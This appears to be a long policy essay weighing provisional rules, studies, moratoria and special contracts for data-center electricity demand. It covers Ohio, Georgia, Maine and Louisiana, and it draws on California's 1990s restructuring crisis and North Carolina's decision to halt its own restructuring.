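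Fifteen months passed between the law and the standards, while new data center requests kept arriving. The delay may have done little damage, because most of those requests are not commitments. Still, a short provisional rule in the fall of 2025, requiring little more than a deposit and a disclosure form, could have sorted many of the serious requests from the speculative ones before the governor stepped in.

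### Georgia finds a gap

Unlike Texas, Georgia set contract terms for very large customers before making the biggest commitment those terms needed to cover. In January 2025 its commission approved new terms to make these customers pay for the infrastructure that serves them. Late that year it approved about 10 GW of new capacity for Georgia Power, mostly because of expected data center demand. That is nearly five times the capacity of the new reactors at the state's Vogtle nuclear plant, according to WABE's *Georgia regulators to investigate data center energy costs* (2026).

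They may not have covered every cost. Households and small businesses pay for power plant fuel through a rate that the commission sets, while data centers pay under a separate system called Real-Time Pricing. Consumer advocates argue that this split leaves other customers paying for infrastructure that brings fuel to the expanded plants, even when only data center demand makes it necessary. Georgia Power's promise to cover costs if the predicted demand doesn't appear wouldn't help with these costs, which arise when the demand does appear.

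In July 2026 the commission opened an investigation into the pricing system and scheduled the first hearings for September. Supporters of provisional rules can fairly count this as a success, because the commission acted and then found a possible gap about 18 months later. A study in 2024 might have missed it, since the advocates raised it in a hearing about actual fuel rates.

But the correction depended on luck. The investigation came out of a settlement in the fuel case, and the commission might not have investigated if the advocates had missed the issue or settled for less. By then the commission had also approved the 10 GW. An investigation can't easily undo the decision to build, though it can change who pays for the fuel supply.

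Florida's rules have led to a different kind of test, a dispute over whether Duke Energy complies with them. Such a dispute can be useful even if it is slow and expensive, because a commission has to decide what its rules require of an actual utility. A study can't lead to this kind of dispute because it sets no requirements for utilities to meet.

Georgia and Texas are part of a much wider move. The number of active and proposed large-load tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025, according to research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle, reported in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026). Utilities increasingly ask for money up front, charge customers who leave early, and set a schedule for how fast a customer's demand may grow. These terms all address the risk that a data center never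 arrives or leaves early, so regulators and utilities in many places seem to have settled on similar protections without waiting for a common study.

The average customer size at which these tariffs apply has also risen. Utilities may have learned that smaller customers don't need special terms, or medium-sized data centers may have lobbied successfully to be excluded. The average can also rise without any correction to existing tariffs if newer ones start with higher thresholds. Evidence of correction would have to come from individual tariffs that a commission adopted, tested and then amended, and most are too new for that.

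### When early rules harden

The main objection to provisional rules is that they may never be corrected, even if their title says "provisional." Supporters of study warn that developers who have invested under the first version will defend it. Also, once the commission has a rule, legislators stop calling, staff move to the next case, and the urgency that produced the first version is gone.

In the invented example, the crude rule saves $224 million only if the perfect one replaces it in month 18. Each month of delay after that costs 2 × $12 million = $24 million, so after a little more than nine months, studying first would have been better. Nine months is not long in utility regulation. Someone who expects a commission to be that late should prefer study, even if they agree that the old terms are bad.

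One reply from supporters is to set a review date, by which the commission must readopt the rule, revise it or let it lapse. The threat of a lapse is stronger than a promise to look again, but if the old terms would then return, developers who preferred them have an incentive to drag out the review. A better design would replace the lapsed rule with stricter terms, so that the companies with the most information want the review to finish. Hawaii used interim terms when it changed its rules for rooftop solar, so there is some experience with regulating in stages.

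The other is a reopener, a clause that lets the commission change certain terms of a contract after the parties sign it. A review date without a reopener protects only future customers. In the example, a reopener that moved all 28 provisional contracts onto the perfect rule would cut the total exposure from $496 million to $160 million, a bigger saving than the crude rule produced by itself. The remaining $160 million would all come from the eight contracts that the utility signed before it had any rule.

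Reopeners make borrowing more expensive for data centers, because lenders charge more if a commission can change what a data center will pay for power. The commission can limit this cost by stating in advance which terms may change and by how much, so that developers know the worst case when they sign. For example, it might reserve the right to raise collateral from 50 to 80 percent of a customer's minimum payments, but not to change the length of the contract.

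The federal proposals show how easily a temporary term can end up without a fixed end date. Under New England's plan, interim service would last up to seven years or until the necessary grid upgrades are in service, whichever is longer. This would keep customers from losing power if someone else delays the upgrades, but it also means that some interim arrangements could still be running in the late 2030s.

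Review dates and reopeners also can't undo a purchase. In 2026 PJM planned an emergency purchase of generating capacity with an initial target of 6,800 MW, close to the shortfall it had identified in July. Utilities then lowered their forecasts of large loads, and by November the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, according to analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Had PJM signed for the full amount in the summer, customers could have paid for more than ten times the capacity they needed. A commission can use a forecast that poor to set a deposit and change it the next year, but it shouldn't rely on one to build power plants.

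## The case for pausing new connections, and the case for individual contracts

Whether a commission studies first or starts with a crude rule, the utility keeps signing contracts on flawed terms. A moratorium, a temporary halt to new connections or permits, prevents this by delaying new contracts until the study is done. That removes the biggest weakness in the case for studying first.

In the earlier hypothetical example of two contracts a month, an 18-month study exposed other customers to $720 million in possible costs, and adopting a crude rule after four months reduced that to $496 million. A pause would reduce it to zero but delay 36 data centers by about nine months each, or 324 months in total. The pause is therefore better than the crude rule if delaying one data center by a month costs the state less than about $1.5 million and no developer gives up and builds elsewhere.

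### AEP Ohio stops signing contracts

The best test of a pause comes from AEP Ohio, which on its own initiative stopped making agreements with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. It didn't ask the state commission for new terms until May 2024, according to the commission's final order, which Walmart (2025) filed as evidence in a Florida rate case. Google complained that AEP Ohio had waited more than a year to tell the commission publicly.

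AEP Ohio had reason to worry about overloading its lines. Central Ohio imports its power over long-distance lines, and its peak demand was about 4,000 MW, of which data centers used 600. The utility had already signed agreements that would add 4,400 MW by 2030. More than 50 customers then asked for over 30,000 MW more, at about 90 sites. The utility's planners found that lines would overload once total demand rose 1,500 MW above 10,000 MW, and that another 3,000 MW would require three new lines at 765 kilovolts, the highest voltage on the US grid.

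But outsiders saw very little of this work. Sidecat, a company on the data centers' side of the case, objected that AEP Ohio had produced only a one-page summary of three scenarios. The pause was meant to give the utility time to study the problem, so it should have been able to show more than that.

In October 2024 the parties filed two rival settlements with the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO). The signers of one included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center subsidiary and a manufacturers' group (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart signed the other.

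The data center companies' version would have covered any new customer above 50 MW, whatever its business, but only where AEP Ohio could prove that the grid lacked capacity. The utility's version covered only data centers, started at 25 MW and required no such proof. The two sides were closer on payments. The companies would have accepted minimum payments for 75 to 85 percent of the contracted capacity, depending on the contract's length, and their trade group conceded that the differences were "a matter of degree". After hearings that ended in January 2025, the commission adopted the utility's version on July 9 and ordered AEP Ohio to end the pause, which had lasted 28 months.

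AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* makes a large data center pay for up to 85 percent of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. A company that contracts for 200 MW and uses 80 pays for 170. The previous minimum was 60 percent, according to *2024 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2024), slides from AEP, the utility's parent company. Customers without strong credit and plenty of cash must also post collateral equal to half their total minimum charges over the contract.

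The contract lasts eight years plus a start-up period of up to four. A customer can leave five years after the start-up period by paying another 36 months of minimum charges. With a four-year start-up period, that adds up to 12 years of minimum charges, the same as staying for the full term. The protection is strong, but it ends well before the equipment wears out. In the earlier example of a $400 million connection paid off over 40 years, $280 million would still be unpaid after year 12.

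### What the shrinking queue proves

AEP's documents indicate that requiring developers to commit money reduced requests less than is usually claimed, though they confirm the usual figures of 30 GW before the requirement and 13 GW after. In October 2024, nine months before the tariff, AEP's slides showed 35 GW in the queue, but developers controlled the building sites for only 11.2 GW. By September 2025 the queue had reached 38 GW, and developers had paid for studies of 13.0 GW, according to AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025).

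A developer needed control of its land to get a study, and the study cost at most $100,000. That fee would hardly deter the developer of a project worth billions, so the land requirement probably caused most of this first drop. AEP Ohio could have asked for a deed, lease or option in 2023. That paperwork alone might have cut the queue by two-thirds, but serious developers spent 28 months waiting in it.

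The second drop came when AEP Ohio offered contracts. WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* reports that developers signed for only 5,642 MW. In a press release quoted in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), the company said that, as it intended, "more speculative or uncertain" projects had not signed. Collateral and 12 years of payments would certainly discourage speculators.

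The wait for power also discouraged developers. Shortly before the offers went out, AEP Ohio (2025) wrote to the developers of all 36 sites that it could serve none of them until about the end of 2031, and some not until around 2033. A company that needs power within two years would refuse that contract even if its project were fully financed. The fall therefore shows how much demand developers would commit to in central Ohio on those terms and dates. It can't show how much of the rest was speculative, because nobody has traced how many of the missing projects went ahead in other states.

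The manufacturers' group argues instead that the drop from 30 GW to 5.6 GW shows the forecast behind the tariff was never sound. The commission had written of "upwards of an additional 30,000 MW" by 2030, although AEP Ohio conceded that the part without signed agreements was uncertain. Commission staff later found that the utility had counted some data center growth twice, according to Scioto Post's *PUCO Staff Confirms AEP Overstated Load Forecasts; Data Center Growth “Double Counted”*.

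But the case for the tariff doesn't depend on a forecast of 30 GW. The existing 4,000 MW, the 4,400 MW under agreement when the case began and the newly signed 5,642 MW total about 14,000 MW, well above the 11,500 MW at which the planners expected overloads. Some of the new demand may lie outside central Ohio, so the margin may be smaller. The tariff has also improved the forecasts. AEP Ohio told Utility Dive that it was changing them to count only demand under signed contracts.

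The commission upheld its order in September 2025, and the manufacturers announced an appeal to the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that the tariff discriminates against one kind of customer and lacks evidence (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *OMA Energy Group to Appeal Discriminatory PUCO Decision to Ohio Supreme Court*, 2025). The case was before the court in March 2026 (The Center Square, *Power company's data center tariffs before Ohio Supreme Court*, 2026). The commission added to the terms in August 2026, ordering further protections for other customers (Ford, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*, 2026).

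Judged by timing, the pause was less effective than the widely cited drop suggests. WOWO reports that AEP Ohio expects about 18,000 MW of projects by 2035, including those under earlier contracts. Developers secured 5,642 MW of that after the tariff took effect, which means they had secured about 12,400 MW, more than two-thirds of the total, before it did. The pause covered only central Ohio and could not change contracts already signed. The tariff exempts those older customers, though AEP Ohio says this could change in a pending rate case.

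### What a pause costs

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market research group in Ohio, objects that the pause and the tariff send investment to other states. Its *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) appeals to Ramsey pricing, an economic rule for recovering fixed costs. The rule is that a utility should charge the highest markups to the customers least likely to change their behavior, so that prices distort choices as little as possible. Households rarely move because of an electric bill, but a data center developer can choose Indiana or Virginia, so the institute concludes that Ohio has the rule backwards.

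This argument is good for lines that already exist but much weaker for lines that a utility would build only because data centers asked for them. If a developer won't pay for the new lines, Ohio's other customers may be better off when it leaves. The institute's point about mobility still matters for the pause, which turned away developers who would have paid in full along with those who wouldn't.

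Google and several other parties also argued that the pause violated Ohio utilities' legal duty to serve customers in their territory. AEP Ohio replied that the duty extends only to reasonable needs, and that connecting everyone could have caused blackouts. Other opponents said the utility was holding data centers captive to win concessions. The pause did give AEP Ohio some leverage, since the companies couldn't connect until the case ended, but they still refused its settlement and fought the case for another nine months.

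A commission could avoid some of these problems by itself authorizing the pause, setting an end date, and exempting projects that need no new regional lines. That exemption would have helped few developers in Ohio, because AEP Ohio's study found that all 36 sites needed regional upgrades.

### Maine, Texas and Lordstown

In 2026, Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it made no exception for a project planned in the town of Jay. Her objection resembled the complaint about serious applicants. On April 29 she set up an advisory council by executive order and directed the state's energy department to work with the utility commission on protecting ratepayers "as soon as possible".

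The department then asked the commission to open an inquiry. In its letter, it requested basic facts: how a large data center would get service, how many had applied, how utilities divide the costs, and whether any tariff already required minimum payments, exit fees or proof of credit (Maine Department of Energy Resources, 2026). A state that doesn't yet know how many data centers have applied can't easily tell how much would be lost by pausing. Maine chose to gather these facts while leaving connections open, so the plan depends on utilities signing few contracts before the commission reports.

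Other governments did halt projects. Texas's governor paused them statewide in August. A town can also stop a data center through its control of land use, even without any say over electric rates. Lordstown, a village in northeastern Ohio, banned all new data centers days after a developer submitted a plan for one. The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously refused to make the village consider the plan, according to Law360's *Ohio Justices Say Moratorium Ends Data Center Site Plan*.

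That ruling matters for deciding whether a pause should exempt pending applications. If it exempts all of them, developers who hear that a pause is coming can avoid it by rushing to file before it starts. But a pause with no exemption, as in Lordstown, can block a developer who had been planning for years.

### Letting the parties negotiate

Supporters of special contracts think pauses and general rules are too blunt. A special contract sets terms between a utility and one customer, with the commission's approval. The utility and the customer know when the data center will open, how fast its demand will grow, which lines it needs and whether it can bring its own generators. A commission writing a rule for every large customer has to guess at these things or use averages. Several opponents of the AEP Ohio tariff made this complaint because the tariff applies the same terms in parts of the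 state with spare capacity as in crowded central Ohio.

Regulators can also approve a contract quickly. Louisiana's commission has approved a major project in under nine months. In August 2025, it voted 4-1 to let Entergy Louisiana build three gas plants, totaling about 2.3 GW, for a Meta data center in Richland Parish. Meta's contract runs for 15 years, which is longer than the Ohio tariff requires, but gas plants commonly run for 30 years or more. If the utility recovered the cost evenly over 30 years, other customers could have to pay the half that remained when the contract ended, unless Meta renewed or someone else needed the power.

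Data center companies say they don't want to leave such bills behind. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates that cover the cost of serving its data centers. In March several large AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers require. These promises help a commission somewhat, because they make it awkward for a company to argue publicly for a subsidy. But a commission can enforce only what is in a tariff or contract, and the companies can keep their word while disputing what it costs to serve them. In the Ohio case, Microsoft, Google and Amazon backed a settlement that, in the view of the commission's staff, let too many data centers avoid long contracts and exit fees.

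### What a confidential discount can hide

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe made the main case against special contracts in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, the 2025 Harvard paper. They reviewed 40 state proceedings on such contracts with data centers and found that commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. A utility that wants to attract a data center can offer it a low price and recover the difference from other customers in a later rate case. If the price is confidential, those customers can't prove it.

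An application by Amazon Data Services (2024) in Ohio shows how little the public may see. The company asked for a discount on the demand figure used to calculate its transmission charges at new data center campuses. The public version blacks out the size of the discount and the demand a campus must reach to qualify, and Amazon filed its study of the economic benefits under seal.

Who gains depends on those missing numbers. Suppose a utility must collect $1 billion a year for transmission from customers with a combined demand of 10,000 MW, including one data center that uses 500 MW. At full price, the data center pays $50 million. If it gets a 20 percent discount, the utility bills it as though it used 400 MW, so it pays about $40 million and the other customers pay roughly $10 million more.

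Utilities answer that this is the wrong comparison, because without the discount the data center might not have come at all. Other customers would then have paid the whole $1 billion, so even with the discount, the data center saves them $40 million a year. This argument holds if the grid has spare capacity. But if serving the data center requires new lines costing $100 million a year, the data center pays about $44 million of the larger total, and other customers pay $56 million a year more than if it had not come. (These figures are invented.) Central Ohio, where every new site needed regional upgrades, looks much more like the second case.

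Commissions defend their secrecy by saying that the law often requires it. In the tariff case, the Ohio commission ruled that several documents were trade secrets and that state law barred their release. It sealed them until July 2027, and their owners can ask for an extension. Data center companies also have a real interest in hiding their expansion plans from competitors.

That is a reason to keep figures from competitors, but not from a consumer advocate. In the same case, the manufacturers let AEP Ohio, their opponent, examine their confidential calculations under a protective agreement, without making the numbers public. A commission could require the same for every special contract and publish the total that other customers stand to pay. Maine's energy department has made a similar request, for access to confidential information from the inquiry and a public explanation of why it needs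 to stay confidential.

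## Does the study shape the rule? Electricity restructuring

In the 1990s California set out to restructure its electricity industry by separating power generation from the wires and opening generation to competition. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) spent more than three and a half years on the question before approving a plan in December 1995. The new market opened in spring 1998. By January 2001 the state had rolling blackouts, and its two largest utilities had stopped paying for power.

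Two of the features that people blame most for the failure came from a private agreement in 1995 and a law in 1996. Judging whether the study was useful therefore requires first establishing how much of the final design it produced.

### Three and a half years of hearings

In April 1992, with California's average electric rates approaching 150 percent of the national average, the California Public Utilities Commission asked its planning staff for a report on the industry's future, according to the commission's *Procedural History and Positions of the Parties*. Staff delivered the report, known as the Yellow Book after its cover, on February 3, 1993. It set out four strategies, ranging from keeping the existing system with some changes to requiring the three big private utilities to sell their power plants.

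The commissioners then held three hearings, and 57 people and organizations testified or sent comments. Joskow (2001), in *California's Electricity Crisis*, traces the inquiry mainly to pressure from industrial customers, who paid much more for power than companies in neighboring states. Several commissioners also told him they had been greatly influenced by a visit in early 1994 to England and Wales, where a competitive electricity market had opened in 1990.

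On April 20, 1994, the commission published its own proposal, the Blue Book. It would let large industrial customers choose their supplier from January 1996, and everyone else by 2002. The commission also proposed adding a "competition transition charge" to every customer's bill to pay off the utilities' stranded costs. These were the costs of expensive old plants and contracts that would lose much of their value once customers could buy cheaper power elsewhere.

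The commission promised a final policy by August 1994, a deadline that Public Utilities Fortnightly's *California Rides the Tiger* (1995) called "wildly optimistic". The Blue Book drew 113 written comments. Between June and October the commissioners held five more hearings, with over 90 people and organizations on the panels. From August 1994 through January 1995, members of the public could speak at 16 hearings around the state, from Eureka to San Diego. The magazine found almost no consensus except that very few people liked the existing system. People wanted lower rates but disagreed about how to get them.

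At the legislature's urging, the commission spent a week in December 1994 taking evidence on stranded costs. In its own history, the commission calls only this part of the inquiry evidentiary. At the other hearings, participants mostly argued for the system they preferred. A working group that anyone could join reported in February 1995.

By then the main dispute was over how the market should work. One camp wanted customers to sign contracts directly with power producers, while the other wanted a pool, a central auction for power whose operator would also run the grid. On May 24, 1995, three of the four sitting commissioners proposed a pool, with direct contracts allowed two years later. The fourth, Jessie Knight, preferred direct contracts from the start. The commission asked for comments on both plans. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* (1995) described the majority's plan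 as a retreat from the free-market approach of the Blue Book.

### The agreement of September 1995

Governor Pete Wilson stepped in to break the deadlock. The California Senate Office of Research's *History of AB1890* describes him as a broker between Southern California Edison, which favored the British model, and the manufacturers and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which favored a different one. On September 11, Edison and the California Manufacturers Association announced a memorandum of understanding (Southern California Edison's *Edison and Coalition Submit Memorandum of Understanding to CPUC* (1995)). An association of large energy users and a group of independent power producers also signed, but no organization of household customers did.

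Every signer got something from the agreement. Edison got a pool, the large customers got the right to buy outside it, and the utilities got their stranded costs back. The parties also divided the pool's work between separate organizations, a power exchange to run the auctions and an independent system operator to run the grid.

This division made the market harder to run. An auction that ignores the limits of power lines can produce a schedule that the grid cannot carry, and the grid operator then has to rearrange it. Sweeney (2002), in *The California Electricity Crisis*, points out that other countries normally gave both jobs to one organization. He suspects that the inefficiency was intended, because traders such as Enron could profit from it, and he finds it hard to think of more innocent explanations. But the split could also have been a compromise. People who wanted a pool were bargaining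 with people who wanted private contracts, and the split gave each side part of what it wanted.

On December 20, 1995, the commission voted 3-2 to approve a plan. Public Utilities Fortnightly reported that the plan followed the broad principles of the September agreement.

Some of the plan clearly came from the inquiry. The commission had proposed consumer choice and the transition charge in the Blue Book, and the sale of power plants goes back to the Yellow Book. A commissioner who left office in 1998 wrote that the Yellow Book's "Strategy D", a restructured industry, was "not that far off the mark" from the final result (*Reforming California*, Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1998). But that also means staff had described something close to the final result before anyone testified.

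The hearings had less influence on how the market would operate. After 41 months of study, four organizations settled the market's structure in one summer. Their agreement combined a pool with direct contracts, both of which had come up in the inquiry, into a system that neither of the commission's May proposals contained. Sweeney judges that system more complex and less coordinated than either proposal.

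### How a capped charge became a capped price

The commission's December order gave customers limited protection. If the transition charge would otherwise push the price of electricity above its January 1996 level, the commission would reduce the charge. Sweeney reads this as a cap on the charge alone, so utilities could still have passed on a rise in the cost of power.

Legislators changed that in 1996. State Senator Steve Peace, a Democrat, led the work on Assembly Bill 1890, which passed with no votes against it. Wilson signed it in September. The law cut rates by 10 percent for households and small businesses and froze rates for everyone else. Each utility's freeze would end once the utility had recovered its stranded costs, or on March 31, 2002, at the latest.

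The rate cut helped make the law popular, but it saved customers less than it appeared to. Utilities financed it with bonds, which customers repaid through a surcharge on their bills. *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis*, a paper by Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen (2001) for the Congressional Budget Office, puts the real reduction at close to zero.

People still dispute who was responsible for the law. Peace's office told the Senate researchers that the commission had already fixed the market's structure and that Wilson had threatened to veto any bill that altered it. The office also listed the rate freeze among the law's additions. After the law passed, the commission dropped a planned environmental review because it said it now had "no discretion" to decide the basic structure of the market (California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 96-12-075* (1996)). It still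 controlled some important details, including how far utilities could protect themselves with long-term contracts.

### What a frozen price does to a utility

The freeze worked only while wholesale power stayed cheap. Planners expected wholesale prices of about $25 to $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh), while the part of the frozen retail price that covered power was about $65. Utilities would use the difference to pay off their stranded costs. If the wholesale price rose above $65, they would lose money on every MWh they bought.

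Suppose a utility has to buy 3 million MWh a month, roughly what Edison would have needed if it bought half of its customers' power. The table shows what the utility gains or loses each month at different wholesale prices. In the middle column it buys everything on the spot market, where power sells for delivery almost immediately. In the right-hand column it has already bought 80 percent of its power at $50 under a long-term contract. (The quantities and the contract price are invented.)

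| Wholesale price per MWh | Everything bought on the spot market | 80 percent bought in advance at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | gains $105 million | gains $57 million |
| $65 | breaks even | gains $36 million |
| $120 | loses $165 million | gains $3 million |
| $250 | loses $555 million | loses $75 million |

A utility that could borrow $2 billion would last about a year on the spot market at $120, and less than four months at $250. The actual figures were similar. According to Joskow, utilities were buying at $120 and selling at $60 to $65 in the summer of 2000, and the average price passed $250 by the end of the year. In October the commission let Edison borrow up to $2 billion to buy power, but by January Edison was effectively insolvent.

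The contract in the right-hand column costs $48 million a month when power is cheap, and a utility's managers could easily regret signing it. That helps explain why the utilities had so few such contracts. Sweeney writes that sellers offered this protection and the utilities turned it down as overpriced. Joskow blames the commission more, because it rejected or restricted the utilities' requests for long-term contracts from 1999 on. Both accounts can be true, since the utilities became more interested in the contracts as the risk became clearer.

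### The crisis of 2000 and 2001

For the market's first two years, prices were close to the forecasts. They started to climb in May 2000, and on June 14 PG&E cut power to 100,000 customers in San Francisco, the first such interruption in its history. In the second half of the year, prices were 500 percent higher than a year earlier.

San Diego's customers had no rate freeze because their utility had already recovered its stranded costs. They paid the market price, which that summer was three times what it had been the year before. They protested, and the legislature capped their rates too. So ending the freeze elsewhere would have saved the utilities, but it would have been very unpopular.

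Edison and PG&E asked the commission to end the rate freeze anyway. By September they were arguing that their remaining plants had become so valuable that no stranded costs were left. The commission refused, and rates stayed frozen for the rest of 2000. Sweeney thinks the commission had the legal power to correct the mistake by reducing the stranded costs that a utility could still recover, which would have ended the freeze for that utility.

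In January 2001 producers stopped selling to the utilities on credit, the power exchange closed, and the state began buying electricity itself. PG&E declared bankruptcy in April with claimed debts of $8.9 billion. Farmer and colleagues cite press reports that the three utilities lost $12 billion to $14 billion in all. The state spent about $10 billion on power between January and August, and retail prices rose about 40 percent in June.

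California's most expensive decision may have been one it made in a hurry. After debating its electricity market for years, the state committed within a few months to buying about $60 billion of power, more than four times the utilities' reported losses. It signed the contracts, some lasting 20 years, when prices were near their peak. By the end of August, wholesale prices were 90 percent below their December level. California had to buy power to prevent blackouts, but it didn't have to buy so much so far ahead.

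### Scarcity, market power and bad design

Some of the price increase would have happened under any system. Farmer and colleagues report that electricity demand in California was 14 percent higher in the summer of 2000 than a year earlier, because of hot weather and a growing economy. A drier year cut hydroelectric output in 11 western states by 16 percent in the first nine months of 2000, and plants burning natural gas had to produce 40 percent more. Gas prices were also rising, and the price of the permits some California plants needed to emit nitrogen oxides rose from $4,000 to more than $45,000 a ton. Generating capacity in the West had grown by only about 1 percent between 1995 and 1999.

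Scarcity also gave producers market power, the ability to raise the price by selling less. Suppose a company owns 1,000 megawatts of plants that cost $50 per MWh to run, and the market price is $100. It earns $50,000 an hour above its running costs. If supplies are tight and holding back 100 megawatts raises the price to $150, it earns $90,000 an hour from the other 900. It can do this without conspiring with anyone. On a mild day, holding back power doesn't work because a competitor supplies what is missing.

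Economists had measured market power before the crisis. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2000), in *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, compared the actual price with an estimate of what it would have been if no producer could influence it. They found that market power had raised the cost of power by about 16 percent, which they considered a minimum. Market power appeared mostly when demand was high, with little sign of it through most of the winter and spring of 1999.

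During the crisis it was hard to tell withholding from breakdowns. Unplanned outages took out about 10 percent of the state's capacity in the winter of 2000–01. Some companies may have been holding plants back, but many of the plants were over 30 years old, and after a hard summer their owners had missed the usual autumn maintenance.

The market's design turned high prices into a collapse. Farmer and colleagues blame the retail price freeze, the limits on long-term contracts, and the auctions, which encouraged producers to bid strategically. The freeze and the contract limits ruined the utilities, and the auctions made things worse. The freeze also kept demand high, since customers had no reason to use less when power became scarce. Even a small drop in consumption, like San Diego's when its customers briefly paid market prices, would have prevented some of the blackouts.

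On this evidence, the freeze did the most damage, and it was the decision least connected to the inquiry. The separate power exchange was a lesser fault. Joskow estimates that design flaws made wholesale prices perhaps 15 percent higher before May 2000. That is a lot of money, but utilities buying at $30 could have survived it. Even with a single well-run pool, they would still have been buying at the spot price and selling at $65.

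### What the inquiry foresaw and what it missed

The inquiry did identify market power as a risk. Participants asked how to keep the ownership of power plants from becoming too concentrated, so the state required the two largest utilities to sell at least half of their fossil-fuel plants. All three utilities eventually sold every such plant they owned in California, to five companies. Long-term contracts were restricted for a similar reason, because the plan's designers feared that utilities would use them to keep control of the producers they were supposed to compete with.

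Both remedies were sensible responses to the danger the study had correctly identified, but together they created a larger one by leaving the utilities with fewer plants, few contracts and a legal duty to supply every customer who stayed. Planners expected customers to move gradually to new suppliers, but only about 3 percent did, representing 12 percent of demand.

According to Joskow, "Nobody broached the possibility" that wholesale power would become more expensive than the frozen retail price. Calculating what would happen in that case takes only a few minutes, and it would have shown that the freeze needed an escape clause.

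The question probably never came up because the parties were fighting over stranded costs. These exist only if market prices are low, because high prices make old power plants valuable. The utilities wanted to recover as much as possible and their opponents wanted to pay as little as possible, so both sides argued about how large the loss from cheap power would be. The commission relied on the parties to raise the important questions, and neither side had a financial reason to raise the possibility of expensive power.

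The timing made the problem worse because legislators added the full price freeze in 1996, after the hearings were over. A commission can test its own proposal for years, but those tests may reveal nothing about a clause that someone else adds later.

Warnings came soon after the market opened, with its official monitors reporting problems from August 1998. In June 1999 the grid operator's surveillance committee recommended letting utilities sign more long-term contracts. In July Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak circulated the first version of their study of market power, *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Deregulated Wholesale Electricity Market* (1999). Prices rose sharply almost a year later.

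California made corrections, but most were small. The grid operator filed about 30 major revisions to its rules in two years, and the power exchange began selling contracts for up to six months ahead. In late 1999 FERC ordered the operator to find fundamental reforms instead of fixing one problem after another, but the operator hadn't finished that work when the crisis began. Joskow found that state officials saw problems but "no rush to fix them". Supporters of provisional rules are right that a rule in force produces facts that hearings don't. California had those facts in time, but the people who could have acted on them were too slow.

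The inquiry may also have contributed to the shortage of power. Joskow argues that developers wouldn't build plants while California and other western states were still arguing about the rules. If so, the long study did harm that nobody counted. Farmer and colleagues doubt this, because developers built just as little in neighboring states that never restructured. Their comparison is useful but not decisive, because a plant in Arizona or Nevada could also sell to California, so uncertainty about California's rules would have affected its value. The simplest explanation for how little was built during much of the 1990s is that the West already had more plants than it needed. Uncertainty probably mattered more toward the end of the decade, when demand was catching up.

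### North Carolina stops in time

North Carolina also studied for years and never opened its market. In April 1997 its legislature created a 23-member study commission, separate from the state's utilities commission, to consider whether customers should be able to choose their electricity supplier. According to *The Southern Grids* (Konschnik, 2019), the study commission hired the research firm RTI to estimate the economic and environmental effects and held public hearings. Large industrial customers wanted competition quickly, as did the city-owned utilities, which hoped to get rid of their shares in a nuclear plant. Households worried that competing suppliers would ignore them.

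In April 2000 the study commission voted unanimously for full retail competition by January 2006. It planned to recommend specific language for a law in 2001. One of its reasons was that competition was "on the way for the entire country". That was a reasonable forecast in early 2000, but it was little evidence of whether competition would help North Carolina.

California's prices began to climb about a month after the vote. By February 2001 the study commission had decided not to seek a law that year. Its co-chair, State Senator David Hoyle, told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, "California absolutely is 99 percent of the problem" (*North Carolina backs off on electricity deregulation*). The members met once more that spring, by one account opening with a moment of silence for California, and then disbanded.

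Alabama and Arkansas also abandoned or postponed their plans, and Nevada's governor twice delayed a market that was supposed to open in January 2000. After 2002, restructuring mostly stopped spreading.

North Carolina avoided California's mistake mainly because of when its study ended. After three years of work, the study's members unanimously recommended competition. If they had started two years earlier and worked at the same speed, the legislature would have received that advice in 1998, when California's market had just opened and nothing had visibly gone wrong.

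This was partly luck, but a state that waits also has more time to see what happens to others. New Mexico's commission used that advantage when it surveyed other states' data center tariffs. North Carolina's members also planned to allow more than five years between their recommendation and full competition. Even if the legislature had passed a law in 2000, it could have postponed opening the market, as Nevada's governor did. A long lead time gives much of the same protection as a long study, even if the study reaches the wrong conclusion.

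But a state that watches others can also give too much weight to one disaster. Most of the states that restructured never had a crisis like California's. Dennis Nightingale, a director at North Carolina's utilities commission, pointed out in 2001 that Pennsylvania was doing quite well. Pennsylvania hadn't made all of its utilities sell their plants at once. If the danger was a price freeze combined with spot purchases, North Carolina could have opened its market without either. Whether North Carolina was right to stop depends on what competition did to prices in states that avoided California's mistakes.

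### Prices in the states that went ahead

The results of restructuring looked bad at first. Borenstein and Bushnell (2015), in *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*, compared average retail prices in states where independent companies produced at least 40 percent of the power with prices in the other states. Between 1997 and 2007, prices rose from 8.8 to 12.0 cents per kilowatt-hour in the restructured states and from 5.7 to 7.2 cents elsewhere. By 2012, prices were still 12.0 cents in the restructured states but had reached 8.6 cents in the others, so both groups saw an increase of about 3 cents over the whole period.

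Borenstein and Bushnell attribute the swing mainly to the price of natural gas. A regulated utility charges the average cost of all its plants, so expensive gas raises its prices only in proportion to the gas it burns. In a competitive market, the most expensive plant needed at the moment sets the price for everyone, and that plant usually burns gas. They estimate that a change in gas prices affects retail prices nearly twice as much in a state where independent companies produce all the power as in one where they produce none.

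They found no statistically clear effect of restructuring itself on retail prices. They estimated that prices rose 0.6 percent a year faster in a fully restructured state, or about 9 percent over the 15 years they studied. The usual margin of error runs from a price about 6 percent lower at the end of the period to one about 27 percent higher, so their result doesn't show that restructuring was harmless.

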